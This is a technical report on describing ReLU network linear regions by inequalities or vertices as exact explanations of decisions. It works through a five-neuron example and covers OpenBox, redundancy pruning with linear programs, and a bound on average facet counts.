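# Half-space and vertex descriptions of ReLU network regions as explanations of decisions

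## ReLU networks and the regions they create

A ReLU network is a neural network whose hidden neurons all apply the rectified linear unit, ReLU(z) = max(z, 0), which leaves a positive number unchanged and replaces a negative one with zero. The network divides its input space into flat-sided pieces, and on each piece its output is a weighted sum of the inputs plus a constant. Balestriero, Humayun and Baraniuk (2024) describe these pieces as tiles in *On the Geometry of Deep Learning*. Each tile is a polytope, an intersection of finitely many half-spaces, where a half-space is everything on one side of a flat boundary. Some tiles are bounded and others extend to infinity.

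The region containing an input can serve as an exact explanation of the network's decision there, because it is derived from the network's own weights. A simplified copy trained to imitate the network may disagree with it. An exact explanation of this kind requires a piecewise linear activation function (the function each neuron applies), such as ReLU.

A simple model that copies a network can behave very differently from it. The widely used method LIME fits a simple model to a complex one's behaviour near a single input. In the experiments in *Enhancing LIME using Neural Decision Trees* (2026), the fit of LIME's linear version fell steeply as the network grew more complex. The fit of a version with ordinary decision trees levelled off or dropped once the network had two or three layers, while a version with soft-edged trees kept a much better fit. On three credit datasets in *Models That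 Are Interpretable But Not Transparent* (2025), LIME explanations used as prediction rules had false positive rates of 19.78%, 15.71% and 3.33%, while every other method in the comparison had a rate of zero. Even a copy that matches almost every prediction can rely on different features from the original, which is a central objection in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018). For reasons like these, *Causal Explanations from the Geometric Properties of ReLU Neural Networks* (Woods, Ryan and Alexander, 2026) takes its explanations of learned control policies directly from the polytopes.

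### Neurons and activation patterns

A hidden neuron multiplies each of its inputs by a weight, adds the results and a constant (its bias), and applies ReLU to the sum. The sum is the neuron's preactivation. If the preactivation is positive, the neuron is on. Otherwise, the neuron is off and outputs zero. The activation pattern of an input to the network records which hidden neurons are on and which are off, using one bit per neuron.

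Authors differ over whether a preactivation of exactly zero counts as on or off. The choice matters little because, as Liu, Cole and colleagues point out in *ReLU Neural Networks, Polyhedral Decompositions, and Persistent Homology* (2023), applying ReLU to zero leaves it unchanged.

A network with two inputs, x1 and x2, and five hidden neurons in two layers is small enough to work by hand. Its first layer is

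- h1 = ReLU(x1 − 1)
- h2 = ReLU(x2 − 1)
- h3 = ReLU(x1 + x2 − 6)

and its second layer, which takes h1, h2 and h3 as inputs, is

- h4 = ReLU(h1 + h2 + h3 − 3)
- h5 = ReLU(h1 − h2 + 2)

The network outputs two scores, A = 2h1 + h4 + 1.5 and B = 2h2 + h5, and the decision is whichever score is higher. The calculation for the input (3, 1.5) is shown below.

| Neuron | Preactivation | Value at (3, 1.5) | State | Output |
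|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | x1 − 1 | 2 | on | 2 |
| 2 | x2 − 1 | 0.5 | on | 0.5 |
| 3 | x1 + x2 − 6 | −1.5 | off | 0 |
| 4 | h1 + h2 + h3 − 3 | −0.5 | off | 0 |
| 5 | h1 − h2 + 2 | 3.5 | on | 3.5 |

Neurons 1, 2 and 5 are on and neurons 3 and 4 are off, so the pattern is 11001. The scores are A = 2 × 2 + 0 + 1.5 = 5.5 and B = 2 × 0.5 + 3.5 = 4.5, and the decision is A.

Five neurons could form 32 on/off patterns, but some of them never occur. For example, no input turns neuron 3 on while neurons 1 and 2 are both off, because x1 and x2 would each have to be at most 1 and add up to more than 6. *Locally Linear Attributes of ReLU Neural Networks* (Sattelberg, Cavalieri and colleagues, 2020) gives a smaller example, a two-neuron network with inputs x and y for the exclusive-or problem. The neurons' boundaries are parallel, so they divide the plane into only three bands. The fourth pattern can't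 occur because it would require x + y to be both at least 0 and at most −1.

### Why the network is affine on each region

A linear region is the set of inputs that share one activation pattern. Within a region, every neuron that is on outputs its preactivation and every neuron that is off outputs zero, so the network's layers combine into a single weighted sum of the inputs plus a constant. Such a function is affine, and strictly speaking it is linear only when the constant is zero.

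The collapse is easy to see in matrix form. Let W and b hold the weights and biases of the first layer, and V and c those of the second. Let D be a diagonal matrix with a 1 for each first-layer neuron that is on and a 0 for each one that is off. The first layer's output is then D(Wx + b), and the second layer's preactivations are

VD(Wx + b) + c = (VDW)x + (VDb + c).

As long as the pattern stays the same, D is fixed, so the right-hand side is a fixed matrix times x plus a fixed vector. Each further layer repeats this step with its own mask. *Unwrapping The Black Box of Deep ReLU Networks* (Sudjianto, Knauth and colleagues, 2020) gives the resulting formula for any number of layers.

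For the pattern 11001 the substitution takes two lines. Neurons 1 and 2 are on, so h1 = x1 − 1 and h2 = x2 − 1. Neurons 3 and 4 drop out, and h5 = (x1 − 1) − (x2 − 1) + 2 = x1 − x2 + 2. Hence

- A = 2(x1 − 1) + 1.5 = 2x1 − 0.5
- B = 2(x2 − 1) + (x1 − x2 + 2) = x1 + x2

At (3, 1.5) these formulas again give 5.5 and 4.5. They also give the right scores at (3.2, 1.5), which has the same pattern, with A = 5.9 and B = 4.7. They don't hold at (4, 3), where neurons 3 and 4 are both on. The formula gives 7.5 for A there, but the network's score is 10.5. The coefficients are the gradients of the two scores, so for a large network, standard gradient computation can produce them without algebra by hand.

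Chu, Hu and colleagues (2018), in *Exact and Consistent Interpretation for Piecewise Linear Neural Networks*, call an explanatory model exact if it is mathematically equivalent to the network. They proved that a piecewise linear network is equivalent to a set of linear classifiers, each valid on one convex polytope. Two inputs in the same polytope therefore get the same classifier as their explanation, and a perturbation can change an input's explanation only if it moves the input out of the polytope.

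Once the states of the earlier neurons are fixed, a neuron's preactivation is an affine function of the input, so the neuron is on (or off) when the input satisfies a single linear inequality, which defines a half-space. A region is the set of inputs that satisfy all these inequalities, so it is an intersection of half-spaces. It is therefore convex, meaning that the line segment between any two of its points stays inside it. *On the Expressive Power of Deep Neural Networks* (2016) contains an early layer-by-layer proof, and *Canonical activation patterns and ReLU pattern varieties* (2026) uses the same argument.

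The literature does not use the term "linear region" consistently. Stargalla, Hertrich and Reichman (2025), in *The Computational Complexity of Counting Linear Regions in ReLU Neural Networks*, found six definitions in common use, no two of them equivalent. The main divide is between definitions based on the neurons and those based only on the function. Hanin and Rolnick (2019), in *Deep ReLU Networks Have Surprisingly Few Activation Patterns*, reserve "linear region" for a connected area on which the function has one formula, and call the set of inputs with one activation pattern an "activation region". The two can differ. If a whole layer is off, the output no longer depends on the input, so many neighbouring activation regions merge into one linear region, which need not be convex.

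This report uses the pattern-based meaning of "linear region" because it is the definition that guarantees a convex polytope. Two neighbouring regions may occasionally have the same formula, so an explanation may end at a border where the formula doesn't change. This never happens in the five-neuron network, because crossing any neuron's boundary changes the slope of A or B.

### Flat boundaries and bent ones

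A neuron switches between on and off at its boundary, the set of inputs where its preactivation is zero. A first-layer neuron's preactivation is a weighted sum of the raw inputs, so its boundary is a hyperplane, a flat surface with one dimension less than the input space. With two inputs the boundary is a line, and with three it is a plane. The boundaries of neurons 1, 2 and 3 are the lines x1 = 1, x2 = 1 and x1 + x2 = 6, which run straight across the whole input plane.

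A second-layer neuron also computes a weighted sum, but its inputs are the outputs of the first layer. The boundary of neuron 4 is h1 + h2 + h3 = 3. In the space whose coordinates are h1, h2 and h3, that is a flat plane. Translated back to x1 and x2, the equation depends on which first-layer neurons are on:

- While neurons 1 and 2 are both on and neuron 3 is off, it reads (x1 − 1) + (x2 − 1) = 3, or x1 + x2 = 5.
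- When neuron 2 is off, h2 is zero and the x2 term disappears. The equation becomes x1 − 1 = 3, or x1 = 4.
- When neuron 1 is off instead, the x1 term disappears and the equation becomes x2 = 4.

The boundary therefore follows the vertical line x1 = 4 upward to (4, 1), runs diagonally to (1, 4), and then continues left along x2 = 4. Its two corners lie on the lines x2 = 1 and x1 = 1, where neurons 2 and 1 switch. Neuron 3 does not affect the boundary because it is off along its entire length. The pieces join without a gap because h1 and h2 shrink continuously to zero as their neurons switch off.

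In general, Hanin and Rolnick proved that, outside a set of weights with probability zero, a neuron's boundary coincides with a single hyperplane inside each region that the earlier layers create, so it can bend only on the boundary of a neuron in an earlier layer. Rolnick and Körding (2019), in *Reverse-Engineering Deep ReLU Networks*, proved the converse under mild conditions, that the boundary bends wherever it meets one from an earlier layer. Boundaries from the same layer cross without bending, as those of neurons 4 and 5 do at (1.5, 3.5).

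The example also contains one of the exceptions. The boundary of neuron 5 crosses the line of neuron 3 at (2, 4) without bending, because h3 has a weight of exactly zero in neuron 5. Training rarely produces exact zeros unless someone prunes the network, but they are common in hand-made examples.

These surfaces are usually called "bent hyperplanes", though they can look very little like hyperplanes. *Characterizing the Discrete Geometry of ReLU Networks* (Gaines and Bi, 2026) shows a network with two inputs in which three first-layer lines cut the plane into seven regions. The boundary of a single second-layer neuron bends at each line it crosses and forms a closed ring of six segments, each splitting a different region in two. A bent hyperplane can even consist of several disconnected parts.

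The regions are convex even though some boundaries bend. The inputs for which neuron 4 is on form a non-convex set, since they wrap around the two corners at (4, 1) and (1, 4), but the lines of neurons 1 and 2 pass through those corners and cut the set into convex parts. A bend always lies on an earlier neuron's boundary, which already separates two regions, so no region contains both sides of a bend. For example, neuron 4 contributes only the straight piece x1 + x2 = 5 to the boundary of the region around (3, 1.5), where neurons 1 and 2 are on.

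### Which networks have exact regions

Hanin and Rolnick showed that the convexity result holds for any piecewise linear activation, including leaky ReLU, which multiplies negative numbers by a small slope instead of replacing them with zero. A smooth activation has no switching points, and its slope changes continuously with the input, so in general no single affine formula is exact throughout a region around an input. Balestriero and colleagues note that a probabilistic version of the theory covers many smooth activations, but that version does not give conditions under which a formula holds exactly.

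This limits the method's use on current language models. According to *Prox* (2026), gated units have largely replaced ReLU in these models, and the most common is SwiGLU, which multiplies one weighted sum by a smooth function of another. *Equivalent Linear Mappings of Large Language Models* (2025) describes a partial workaround that makes the layer linear by fixing the smooth factor at its value for one particular input. The resulting map reproduces the layer's output at that input, but it comes with no polytope of neighbouring inputs on which it stays exact. The geometry of regions therefore applies in full to networks that use ReLU or another piecewise linear activation throughout, such as the small control policies that Woods and colleagues study.

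The scores are A = 2x1 − 0.5 and B = x1 + x2 throughout some polytope that contains the input (3, 1.5). To present that polytope to a person as an explanation, one has to list either its corners or the inequalities that bound it. How should one describe the polytope, and how does the description grow as the network gains neurons and inputs?

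## Describing a region by inequalities

An H-representation describes a polytope as a list of linear inequalities, one for each half-space (hence the H). In matrix form, the polytope is the set of all points x for which Gx ≤ g, where each row of the matrix G and the matching entry of the vector g give one inequality. For regions of a ReLU network, Ponomarchuk, Koutschan and Moser (2022), in *Unboundedness of Linear Regions of Deep ReLU Neural Networks*, give a list with exactly one inequality per hidden neuron. The form is the same whether or not the region is bounded. They also point out that every region is unbounded in a network with fewer hidden neurons than inputs.

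The inequalities use ≤ and ≥, so the polytope includes its own boundary, where the formulas of the regions on either side agree.

### One inequality per neuron

A first-layer neuron's inequality is already written in terms of the inputs. For deeper neurons, Liu and colleagues compute the coefficients recursively, one layer at a time.

Let W_k and b_k hold the weights and biases of layer k, and let D_k be the layer's on/off mask, the same kind of diagonal matrix as D above. The recursion computes a matrix M_k and a vector t_k such that the preactivations of layer k equal M_k x + t_k throughout the region:

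- M_1 = W_1 and t_1 = b_1
- M_k = W_k D_(k−1) M_(k−1)
- t_k = W_k D_(k−1) t_(k−1) + b_k

A neuron that is off needs a preactivation of at most zero, which already has the form "≤". A neuron that is on needs a preactivation of at least zero, so its inequality has to be multiplied by −1 to match. If S_k is the diagonal matrix with −1 for each neuron that is on and +1 for each one that is off, the inequalities for layer k are

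S_k M_k x ≤ −S_k t_k.

For a deeper layer, the left-hand side is S_k W_k D_(k−1) M_(k−1) x. Each neuron's coefficients are the product, in order, of its sign, its weights, the previous layer's mask and the previous layer's coefficients. Stacking the inequalities of all the layers gives G and g.

In the five-neuron network, the input (3, 1.5) has the pattern 11001, so the first-layer mask keeps neurons 1 and 2 and removes neuron 3. The first layer gives x1 ≥ 1, x2 ≥ 1 and x1 + x2 ≤ 6 directly. The second layer takes one step of the recursion:

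- Neuron 4 has weights (1, 1, 1) and bias −3. The mask reduces the weights to (1, 1, 0), so the preactivation is (x1 − 1) + (x2 − 1) − 3 = x1 + x2 − 5. The neuron is off, which gives x1 + x2 ≤ 5.
- Neuron 5 has the preactivation x1 − x2 + 2, as before. The neuron is on, which gives x2 ≤ x1 + 2.

Neuron 3 contributes nothing to the second layer here, but the list still includes an inequality for it, because the formulas for the scores could change if it switched on.

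The recursion needs only an activation pattern, and a pattern that never occurs produces a list of inequalities that no point satisfies. Starting from a real input avoids this, since that input satisfies every inequality. An inequality can also hold for every point. For example, when all three first-layer neurons are off, neuron 4's preactivation is −3 regardless of the input, so its inequality becomes 0 ≤ 3.

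Published counts of the inequalities differ by a factor of two. Chu and colleagues count 2n for n hidden neurons because they allow activation functions with any number of linear pieces, and a middle piece has both a lower and an upper limit. Each of ReLU's two pieces has only one finite limit, so n inequalities are enough.

### Adding the decision

The five inequalities determine which formulas apply, but not the decision. At (2, 2), which satisfies all five, the scores are A = 3.5 and B = 4, so the network chooses B. Score A is at least as high as score B when 2x1 − 0.5 ≥ x1 + x2, which simplifies to x1 − x2 ≥ 0.5. Adding this sixth inequality cuts the linear region down to the decision region for A.

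A network that chooses among K classes needs K − 1 such inequalities, one for each rival of the winning class. *Provable Robustness of ReLU networks via Maximization of Linear Regions* (Croce, Andriushchenko and Hein, 2018) obtains each one by subtracting the rival's coefficients and constant from the winner's and requiring the result to be at least zero. The complete list has n + K − 1 inequalities. In a control policy, the classes are the available actions.

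Many classifiers use softmax to turn their scores into probabilities. Softmax raises e to the power of each score and divides by the sum of these powers over all classes. The formula isn't linear, but the class with the highest score also has the highest probability, because the exponential function always increases and the sum is the same for every class. At (3, 1.5), the scores 5.5 and 4.5 become probabilities of about 0.73 and 0.27. The predicted class can therefore be found by comparing the scores, which are affine within the region.

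Woods and colleagues state the class inequalities with the output function σ applied to both sides, where σ can be any function. The linear version is equivalent only if σ preserves the order of the scores, as softmax does. A function that gives two different scores the same output doesn't preserve their order.

With two classes, a minimum confidence level can still be expressed as one linear inequality. For A to have a probability of at least 90%, its score must exceed B's by at least ln 9, or about 2.2. With three or more classes, the condition is harder to express because it involves a sum of exponentials, and the set of inputs that meet it generally has a curved boundary.

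### Reading the list as an explanation

The full list for the decision at (3, 1.5) has six inequalities. The last column gives the margin by which the input satisfies each inequality. For a neuron, the margin is the absolute value of the preactivation, and for the decision, it is the gap between the two scores.

| Source of the line | Inequality | Margin at (3, 1.5) |
|---|---|---|
| Neuron 1 is on | x1 ≥ 1 | 2 |
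| Neuron 2 is on | x2 ≥ 1 | 0.5 |
| Neuron 3 is off | x1 + x2 ≤ 6 | 1.5 |
| Neuron 4 is off | x1 + x2 ≤ 5 | 0.5 |
| Neuron 5 is on | x2 ≤ x1 + 2 | 3.5 |
| A beats B | x1 − x2 ≥ 0.5 | 1 |

The inequalities would explain the decision as follows: "The network chose A because x1 and x2 are both at least 1, their sum is at most 6 and at most 5, x2 is at most x1 + 2, and x1 is at least x2 + 0.5."

The six conditions together guarantee decision A, but A doesn't require all of them, so the word "because" needs some care here. The input (4, 3) breaks two of the conditions, since its coordinates add up to 7, and the network still chooses A, by 10.5 to 7. The last condition compares A with B, and the other five define where that comparison is valid.

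Each inequality comes from one neuron or one rival class. Woods and colleagues see this as the main strength of the H-representation, because it shows how the earlier layers led to the region, which a list of vertices doesn't.

The list also shows how far the input can move without changing the decision. Dividing a margin by the length of the line's coefficient vector gives the straight-line distance to that boundary. For neuron 4, the distance is 0.5/√2, or about 0.35, which is the shortest distance to any neuron's boundary. For the decision line, it is 1/√2, or about 0.71. Croce and colleagues proved that when a neuron's boundary is the nearest, as here, its distance is a safe radius, meaning that no smaller change to the input can alter the decision. When the decision boundary is nearest, its distance is exactly the smallest change that can alter the decision. The safe radius can be smaller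 than that change. In the example, the nearest point where A loses its lead is (2.5, 2), at twice the safe radius of 0.35.

### The "why" procedure

Woods, Ryan and Alexander presented an algorithm for producing such explanations at a York conference in June 2025, and released a version of the paper as a preprint in May 2026. Its intended use is on control policies that a network has learned by reinforcement learning, that is, by trial and error with rewards. Up to the point where it removes redundant inequalities, the algorithm has six steps:

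1. Run the network on the input and record its output.
2. For each hidden layer, record a 1 for every neuron that is on and a 0 for every neuron that is off.
3. Join the layers' bits into one activation pattern.
4. Build the inequalities of the polytope P that belongs to this pattern, using the recursion of Liu and colleagues.
5. Identify the class with the highest output.
6. Add the inequalities that make this class beat each of its rivals. The result is a smaller polytope inside P.

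For (3, 1.5), steps 1 to 3 give the pattern 11001, step 4 gives the first five lines of the table, and steps 5 and 6 identify A and add the sixth line. The algorithm then removes every line that the others already imply and returns the rest as the explanation. Woods and colleagues call this result "minimally complete", meaning that it contains just enough information to account for the decision. Their "why not" explanations, which concern a decision the network didn't make, begin with the same steps.

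The procedure looks at a single region, so it doesn't need to map the whole network. Woods and colleagues describe the computation up to the pruning step as constant, reasoning that it amounts to one pass through the network, but this leaves out the work of computing the coefficients. Chu and colleagues count the multiplications, and under their formula each layer after the first takes d + 1 times as many as in an ordinary pass, where d is the number of inputs. For a small image classifier in their paper, with 784 inputs and hidden layers of 8 and 2 neurons, finding the pattern takes 6,288 multiplications and finding the coefficients takes 15,700. Both are trivial for a computer, and making the list of inequalities readable is the harder problem.

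### OpenBox and its experiments

The approach goes back at least to OpenBox, a method Chu and colleagues introduced in 2018. OpenBox computes the coefficients of the linear classifier for an input with an explicit formula, without sampling or fitting. It finds the activation pattern of each training example and stores a classifier and its polytope for each new pattern.

Chu and colleagues required explanations to be exact and consistent. Consistency means that similar inputs get similar explanations. OpenBox guarantees this only inside a region, because the coefficients can change abruptly at the border. To measure consistency, Chu and colleagues compared the explanations of 600 test images from each of two data sets with those of the images' nearest neighbours. The two explanations were identical for about half the images. LIME's explanations for neighbouring images were less similar.

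An OpenBox explanation consists of "decision features", which are the coefficients of a class's score, and "polytope boundary features", which are the coefficients of the inequalities that bound the region. In the five-neuron example, the decision features are (2, 0) for A and (1, 1) for B, and the boundary features of neuron 4 are (1, 1). When the input is an image, each set of features has one coefficient per pixel, so it can be displayed as a picture.

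The experiments used one synthetic data set and two sets of clothing photographs from Fashion-MNIST, a standard collection of greyscale images with 784 pixels each. The synthetic set had 20,000 points in two dimensions. A network with 22 hidden neurons classified 99.9% of them correctly and used 266 of about 4.2 million conceivable activation patterns. For the photographs, one task was to tell ankle boots from bags and the other was to tell coats from pullovers. Each task had 8,000 training images and 6,000 test images, and the networks had ten hidden neurons.

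Chu and colleagues trained each network twice, once normally and once with constraints that kept its weights non-negative and sparse (mostly zero). The constraints barely affected accuracy:

| Model | Boots or bags: test accuracy | Patterns used | Coats or pullovers: test accuracy | Patterns used |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 99.9% | 78 | 86.8% | 23 |
| Non-negative, sparse network | 99.9% | 3 | 86.7% | 18 |
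| Logistic regression | 99.7% | none | 83.9% | none |

On the harder task, the ordinary network's decision features were cluttered, while the constrained network's highlighted the collar and breast of the coats and the shoulders of the pullovers.

The constraints also made the inequalities easier to interpret. When all the coefficients are non-negative, a neuron is on if the image is bright enough in the places that the neuron's picture highlights. For boots and bags, one region contained 7,988 of the 8,000 training images and needed two inequalities after pruning. The picture for one showed features of a boot, and the picture for the other showed features of a bag. For coats and pullovers, the largest region contained 7,874 of the 8,000 images and needed four inequalities.

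These results are encouraging, but the setting was favourable. Each constrained network had ten neurons, and one region covered over 98% of the training images, so the network was nearly a single linear classifier. Chu and colleagues also judged readability by looking at the pictures themselves. They imposed both constraints together, so the experiments don't show how much sparsity contributes alone.

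Later work has mostly developed the linear formula and paid less attention to the inequalities. Barua, Ahmed and Begum (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability of ReLU Neural Networks Through Piecewise-Affine Mapping*, compute the formula for one data point at a time and use it to rank the input features by importance. Their rankings never changed over 50 runs with different random seeds, while LIME's average rank correlation between runs ranged from 0.73 down to 0.09, with the lowest value on a spam data set with 57 features. This consistency is expected because their method uses no random sampling. It shows that the explanation is reproducible, but not that it is easy to understand.

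Lim, Jo and colleagues (2024), in *Pathwise Explanation of ReLU Neural Networks*, object to using every neuron at once. In their small example, two first-layer neurons feed one second-layer neuron, and where all three are on, the output is −2x1 + 5. The input x2 affects both first-layer neurons, but it is missing from this formula because they contribute −x1 + x2 and −x1 − x2 + 4, and the x2 terms cancel. Lim and colleagues therefore explain a decision through a chosen subset of connected neurons, which can reveal such opposing effects. However, the formula for one subset generally doesn't equal the network's output, so a user loses the exactness that motivated the use of regions.

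### Long lists of long inequalities

The worked example is unusually easy to read because it has two inputs, five neurons and whole-number weights, some of them zero. In an ordinary fully connected network, every first-layer neuron has a non-zero weight for every input, and deeper neurons depend on all the inputs through earlier layers. Each inequality then has d coefficients, one per input, and a threshold, so the unpruned list contains n(d + 1) numbers, not counting the decision lines.

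A small control policy with eight inputs and two hidden layers of 64 neurons would produce 128 inequalities containing 1,152 numbers. Doubling the number of neurons doubles the number of inequalities, and doubling the number of inputs makes each inequality about twice as long. Even a single inequality can be hard to interpret, because it may add quantities with different units, such as a speed and an angle. Pruning can reduce the number of inequalities but not their length.

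Woods and colleagues acknowledge that their explanations are "arguably not very satisfying" for these reasons. They propose two remedies, sparser weights and fewer inputs, but test neither. For sparsity, they suggest network pruning, which deletes weights, or training with an L1 penalty, which pushes weights towards zero. They also mention dropout, which turns off random neurons during training but doesn't by itself set any weights to zero.

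The best support for sparse weights comes from OpenBox, but the benefit probably fades with depth. If every neuron keeps only three incoming weights, a first-layer inequality involves three inputs. A second-layer neuron draws on three first-layer neurons, so its inequality can involve up to nine inputs, and a third-layer inequality up to 27. Neurons that are off break some of these connections, but a policy with eight inputs could still have dense inequalities from the second layer onwards. The decision inequalities come after the last hidden layer, so they are the least likely to become short, even though they are the only ones that compare one decision with another.

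Common training penalties don't reliably simplify the regions either. Barua and colleagues tried an L1 penalty on the neurons' activations and an L2 penalty on the weights, which keeps weights small without making them zero. The effects on the number of regions were inconsistent, and the L2 penalty sometimes increased it. These experiments didn't directly test sparse weights, but they are a reason not to assume that any standard penalty will help.

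Woods and colleagues suggest reducing the number of inputs with principal component analysis, which replaces the original variables with fewer weighted combinations of them. An inequality in three components is short, but each component usually mixes all the original variables, so rewriting the inequality in those variables makes it dense again. Leaving out unimportant inputs before training avoids this problem but may lose information that the network needs. Control policies often have few inputs, so they suit this kind of explanation better than image classifiers do.

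### Tests with people

Woods and colleagues report no user study. They say their explanations need feedback from real users and regulators, for example in the maritime industry. Chu and colleagues and Barua and colleagues didn't test their explanations on people either.

The closest evidence comes from *An empirical evaluation of the comprehensibility of decision table, tree and rule* (2011). It compared decision tables, decision trees, rules with one variable per condition, and "oblique" rules, whose conditions are weighted sums of several variables, like the inequalities of a region. People using the decision tables were the most accurate, fastest and most confident. That counts against weighted sums as a format for the general reader, although the rules didn't describe regions of a neural network.

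In *Rules or Weights?*, Bin Rawshan, Wang and Lim (2026) gave 340 people explanations of two small neural networks, one that predicts wine quality and one that predicts whether mushrooms are edible. Participants saw a weight for each of six attributes, rules in the form of a decision tree with one threshold per step, or both. They had to predict the network's output or change one attribute to change the output. Weights helped most with the wine, where the attributes had roughly linear effects, and rules helped most with the mushrooms, where the effects were less linear. Participants did worse at changing the output than at predicting it. Earlier studies reviewed in the paper also differ on which format is better.

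For each line of a region's H-representation, the reader has to calculate a weighted sum, as with the weights in the study, and then compare it with a threshold, as with the rules. The weights required one sum over six attributes, whereas the control policy with 128 hidden neurons would require at least 128 sums over eight inputs before pruning. The study therefore gives little reason to expect that people could use a full list unaided.

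However, length may not be the best measure of difficulty. *How do Humans Understand Explanations from Machine Learning Systems?* (2018) reports experiments in which people checked whether a system's output was consistent with its input and the explanation given. Some kinds of added complexity slowed them down considerably, while others made little difference. For inequalities, it matters whether extra lines or extra variables within a line add more difficulty, since pruning reduces the number of lines and sparse weights reduce the number of variables in each.

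## How many inequalities a region needs

The raw H-representation of a region has one inequality per hidden neuron. Removing every redundant inequality gives the pruned H-representation, which has at most two inequalities per input variable when averaged over the regions of a network, however many neurons there are. Woods and colleagues write that each neuron adds a constraint to every polytope, so the length of an explanation grows linearly with the size of the network. This is true of the raw list but usually not of the pruned list, which their algorithm returns.

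### Redundant inequalities

An inequality is redundant if the others in the list imply it, so removing it leaves the polytope unchanged. In the five-neuron network, the raw list for the linear region around (3, 1.5) is x1 ≥ 1, x2 ≥ 1, x1 + x2 ≤ 6, x1 + x2 ≤ 5 and x2 ≤ x1 + 2. Neuron 3's inequality, x1 + x2 ≤ 6, is redundant because neuron 4's inequality, x1 + x2 ≤ 5, implies it. Removing any of the other four would enlarge the region. The region therefore has four facets, which are flat sides with one dimension less than the polytope.

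The decision inequality x1 − x2 ≥ 0.5 makes two more lines redundant. Since x2 is at least 1, x1 must be at least 1.5, so x1 ≥ 1 follows. And if x2 is at most x1 − 0.5, it is certainly at most x1 + 2. The six inequalities for the decision region shrink to three:

- x2 ≥ 1 (neuron 2)
- x1 + x2 ≤ 5 (neuron 4)
- x1 − x2 ≥ 0.5 (A beats B)

Redundancy depends on the rest of the list. The linear region needs x1 ≥ 1, while the smaller decision region inside it doesn't.

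Trained networks have redundant inequalities too. In *Traversing the Local Polytopes of ReLU Neural Networks*, Xu, Vaughan and colleagues (2021) trained a network with two inputs and one layer of 20 neurons. In their example region, four of the 20 lines form the boundary and the other 16 are redundant.

### The linear-program test

A drawing shows which inequalities matter when there are two inputs, but with more inputs a computer can test each inequality by solving a linear program, which means maximising a linear function subject to linear inequalities. To test s·x ≤ t, it maximises s·x over the points that satisfy all the other inequalities. If the maximum is at most t, the inequality is redundant. For neuron 3, the maximum of x1 + x2 under the other four inequalities is 5, which is below the threshold of 6, so its inequality is redundant.

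Woods and colleagues state the test in this form, which doesn't cover the case where the program is unbounded. To test x2 ≥ 1 in the linear region, the program minimizes x2 under the remaining inequalities, but these put no lower bound on x2. The point (1, −1000) satisfies all of them, and so do points with even lower x2. The solver therefore returns "unbounded" instead of a number to compare with the threshold.

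Fukuda (2004) gives the usual safeguard in *Is there any efficient algorithm to remove redundant inequalities*. It keeps the tested inequality in the program but relaxes its threshold by one, so that s·x ≤ t becomes s·x ≤ t + 1. In the example, x2 ≥ 1 becomes x2 ≥ 0. The smallest possible x2 is then 0, which violates the original inequality, so that inequality is needed.

The relaxation never changes the result of the test. Suppose some point satisfies all the other inequalities but violates the tested one, perhaps by a wide margin. Every point on the straight line from the region to that point also satisfies the other inequalities, and the points on the line just outside the region violate the tested inequality by less than one. The relaxed program can find those points. Gaines and Bi use the relaxed version, partly because it reduces errors from limited numerical precision.

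A program should also delete each redundant inequality before testing the next. If neuron 3 had a threshold of 5 instead of 6, neurons 3 and 4 would produce the same inequality. Each copy would be redundant while the other was on the list, so a program that tested both before deleting either would delete both, and the region would lose that side.

Xu and colleagues describe an equivalent approach, which is to reverse the tested inequality and check whether any point satisfies the new list. No point has both x1 + x2 ≥ 6 and x1 + x2 ≤ 5, so neuron 3's inequality is redundant. If some points do satisfy the new list, they normally belong to a neighbouring region, where the tested neuron has the opposite state, so counting a region's facets is the same as counting its neighbours.

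### What pruning costs

Woods and colleagues give the complexity of a "why" explanation as O(n), meaning that it grows in proportion to the number of neurons, n. This counts the linear programs to be solved (strictly n + K − 1, with the decision inequalities for K classes). The total running time also depends on how long each program takes, which increases with the size of the network and its input. Fukuda, Gärtner and Szedlák (2015), in *Combinatorial Redundancy Detection*, give the running time of the plain method as the number of constraints multiplied by the time to solve one program, which depends on the number of constraints and variables.

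The *Polyhedral FAQ* for cddlib, a software library for computing with polytopes, estimates that solving one linear program with the standard simplex method takes roughly nd³ steps in practice. Pruning then takes about n²d³ steps, so doubling the number of neurons quadruples the work. For the control policy with eight inputs and 128 hidden neurons, this comes to about 8 million steps, which is very little work for a computer.

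A method by Clarkson, which Fukuda and colleagues describe as the fastest in practice, solves as many linear programs but keeps them small. It maintains a short list of inequalities already shown to be necessary and tests each new inequality against only that list. If the short list implies the new inequality, so does the full list, and the inequality can be removed. If not, the method draws a ray from a point inside the polytope towards the linear program's solution. The first boundary the ray hits belongs to a necessary inequality missing from the short list, although it may not be the one being tested.

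Each linear program in Clarkson's method has at most m inequalities, where m is the number of facets. The method needs a point strictly inside the polytope, and finding one normally takes extra linear programs. The input being explained can usually serve as this point, because it satisfies every inequality strictly unless a preactivation is exactly zero or two scores tie. For a region of the control policy with 16 facets, the same rule of thumb gives about 1 million steps instead of 8 million. If d and m stay fixed while the network grows, the work is roughly proportional to n, so O(n) is a fair description of Clarkson's method, though not of the plain method that Woods and colleagues present. According to cddlib, early tests on highly redundant lists showed a "huge acceleration".

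### Why the average is at most 2d

How much pruning helps depends on how many facets regions have. Gaines and Bi (ICLR 2026) proved that the regions of a fully connected ReLU network have at most 2d facets on average, where d is the number of inputs, regardless of the network's width or depth. With eight inputs, for example, the limit is 16. A box has exactly 2d facets, two for each input, so the average region has no more facets than a box.

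The theorem holds for almost all weights, meaning that randomly chosen weights satisfy its assumptions with probability one. The exceptions include networks where pieces of two boundaries are exactly parallel or more than d boundaries meet at one point.

The proof begins by counting facets. Every facet separates exactly two regions, so summing the facets over all regions counts each one twice. If a network has R regions and F facets, the average number of facets per region is 2F/R, and the theorem is equivalent to F ≤ dR.

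Gaines and Bi prove this claim by removing one neuron at a time from the last layer. Suppose F ≤ dR holds for the network without a certain neuron. Putting the neuron back adds its boundary, which the other neurons' boundaries divide into r pieces. Each piece cuts one old region in two, so the number of regions rises by r. The r pieces are new facets, and the new boundary also cuts q old facets in two, so the number of facets rises by r + q.

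What remains is to limit q. The new boundary is a surface of dimension d − 1, and its r pieces meet one another at the q places where it crosses old facets. The pieces therefore play the part of regions, and the crossings the part of facets, in a space with one dimension less. Applying the claim there gives q ≤ (d − 1)r, and so

F + r + q ≤ dR + r + (d − 1)r = d(R + r).

The right-hand side is d times the new number of regions, so the claim still holds after the neuron is added back. The argument starts from the case of a single neuron, which gives two regions with one facet each, and the case of one dimension, where every region is an interval with at most two ends.

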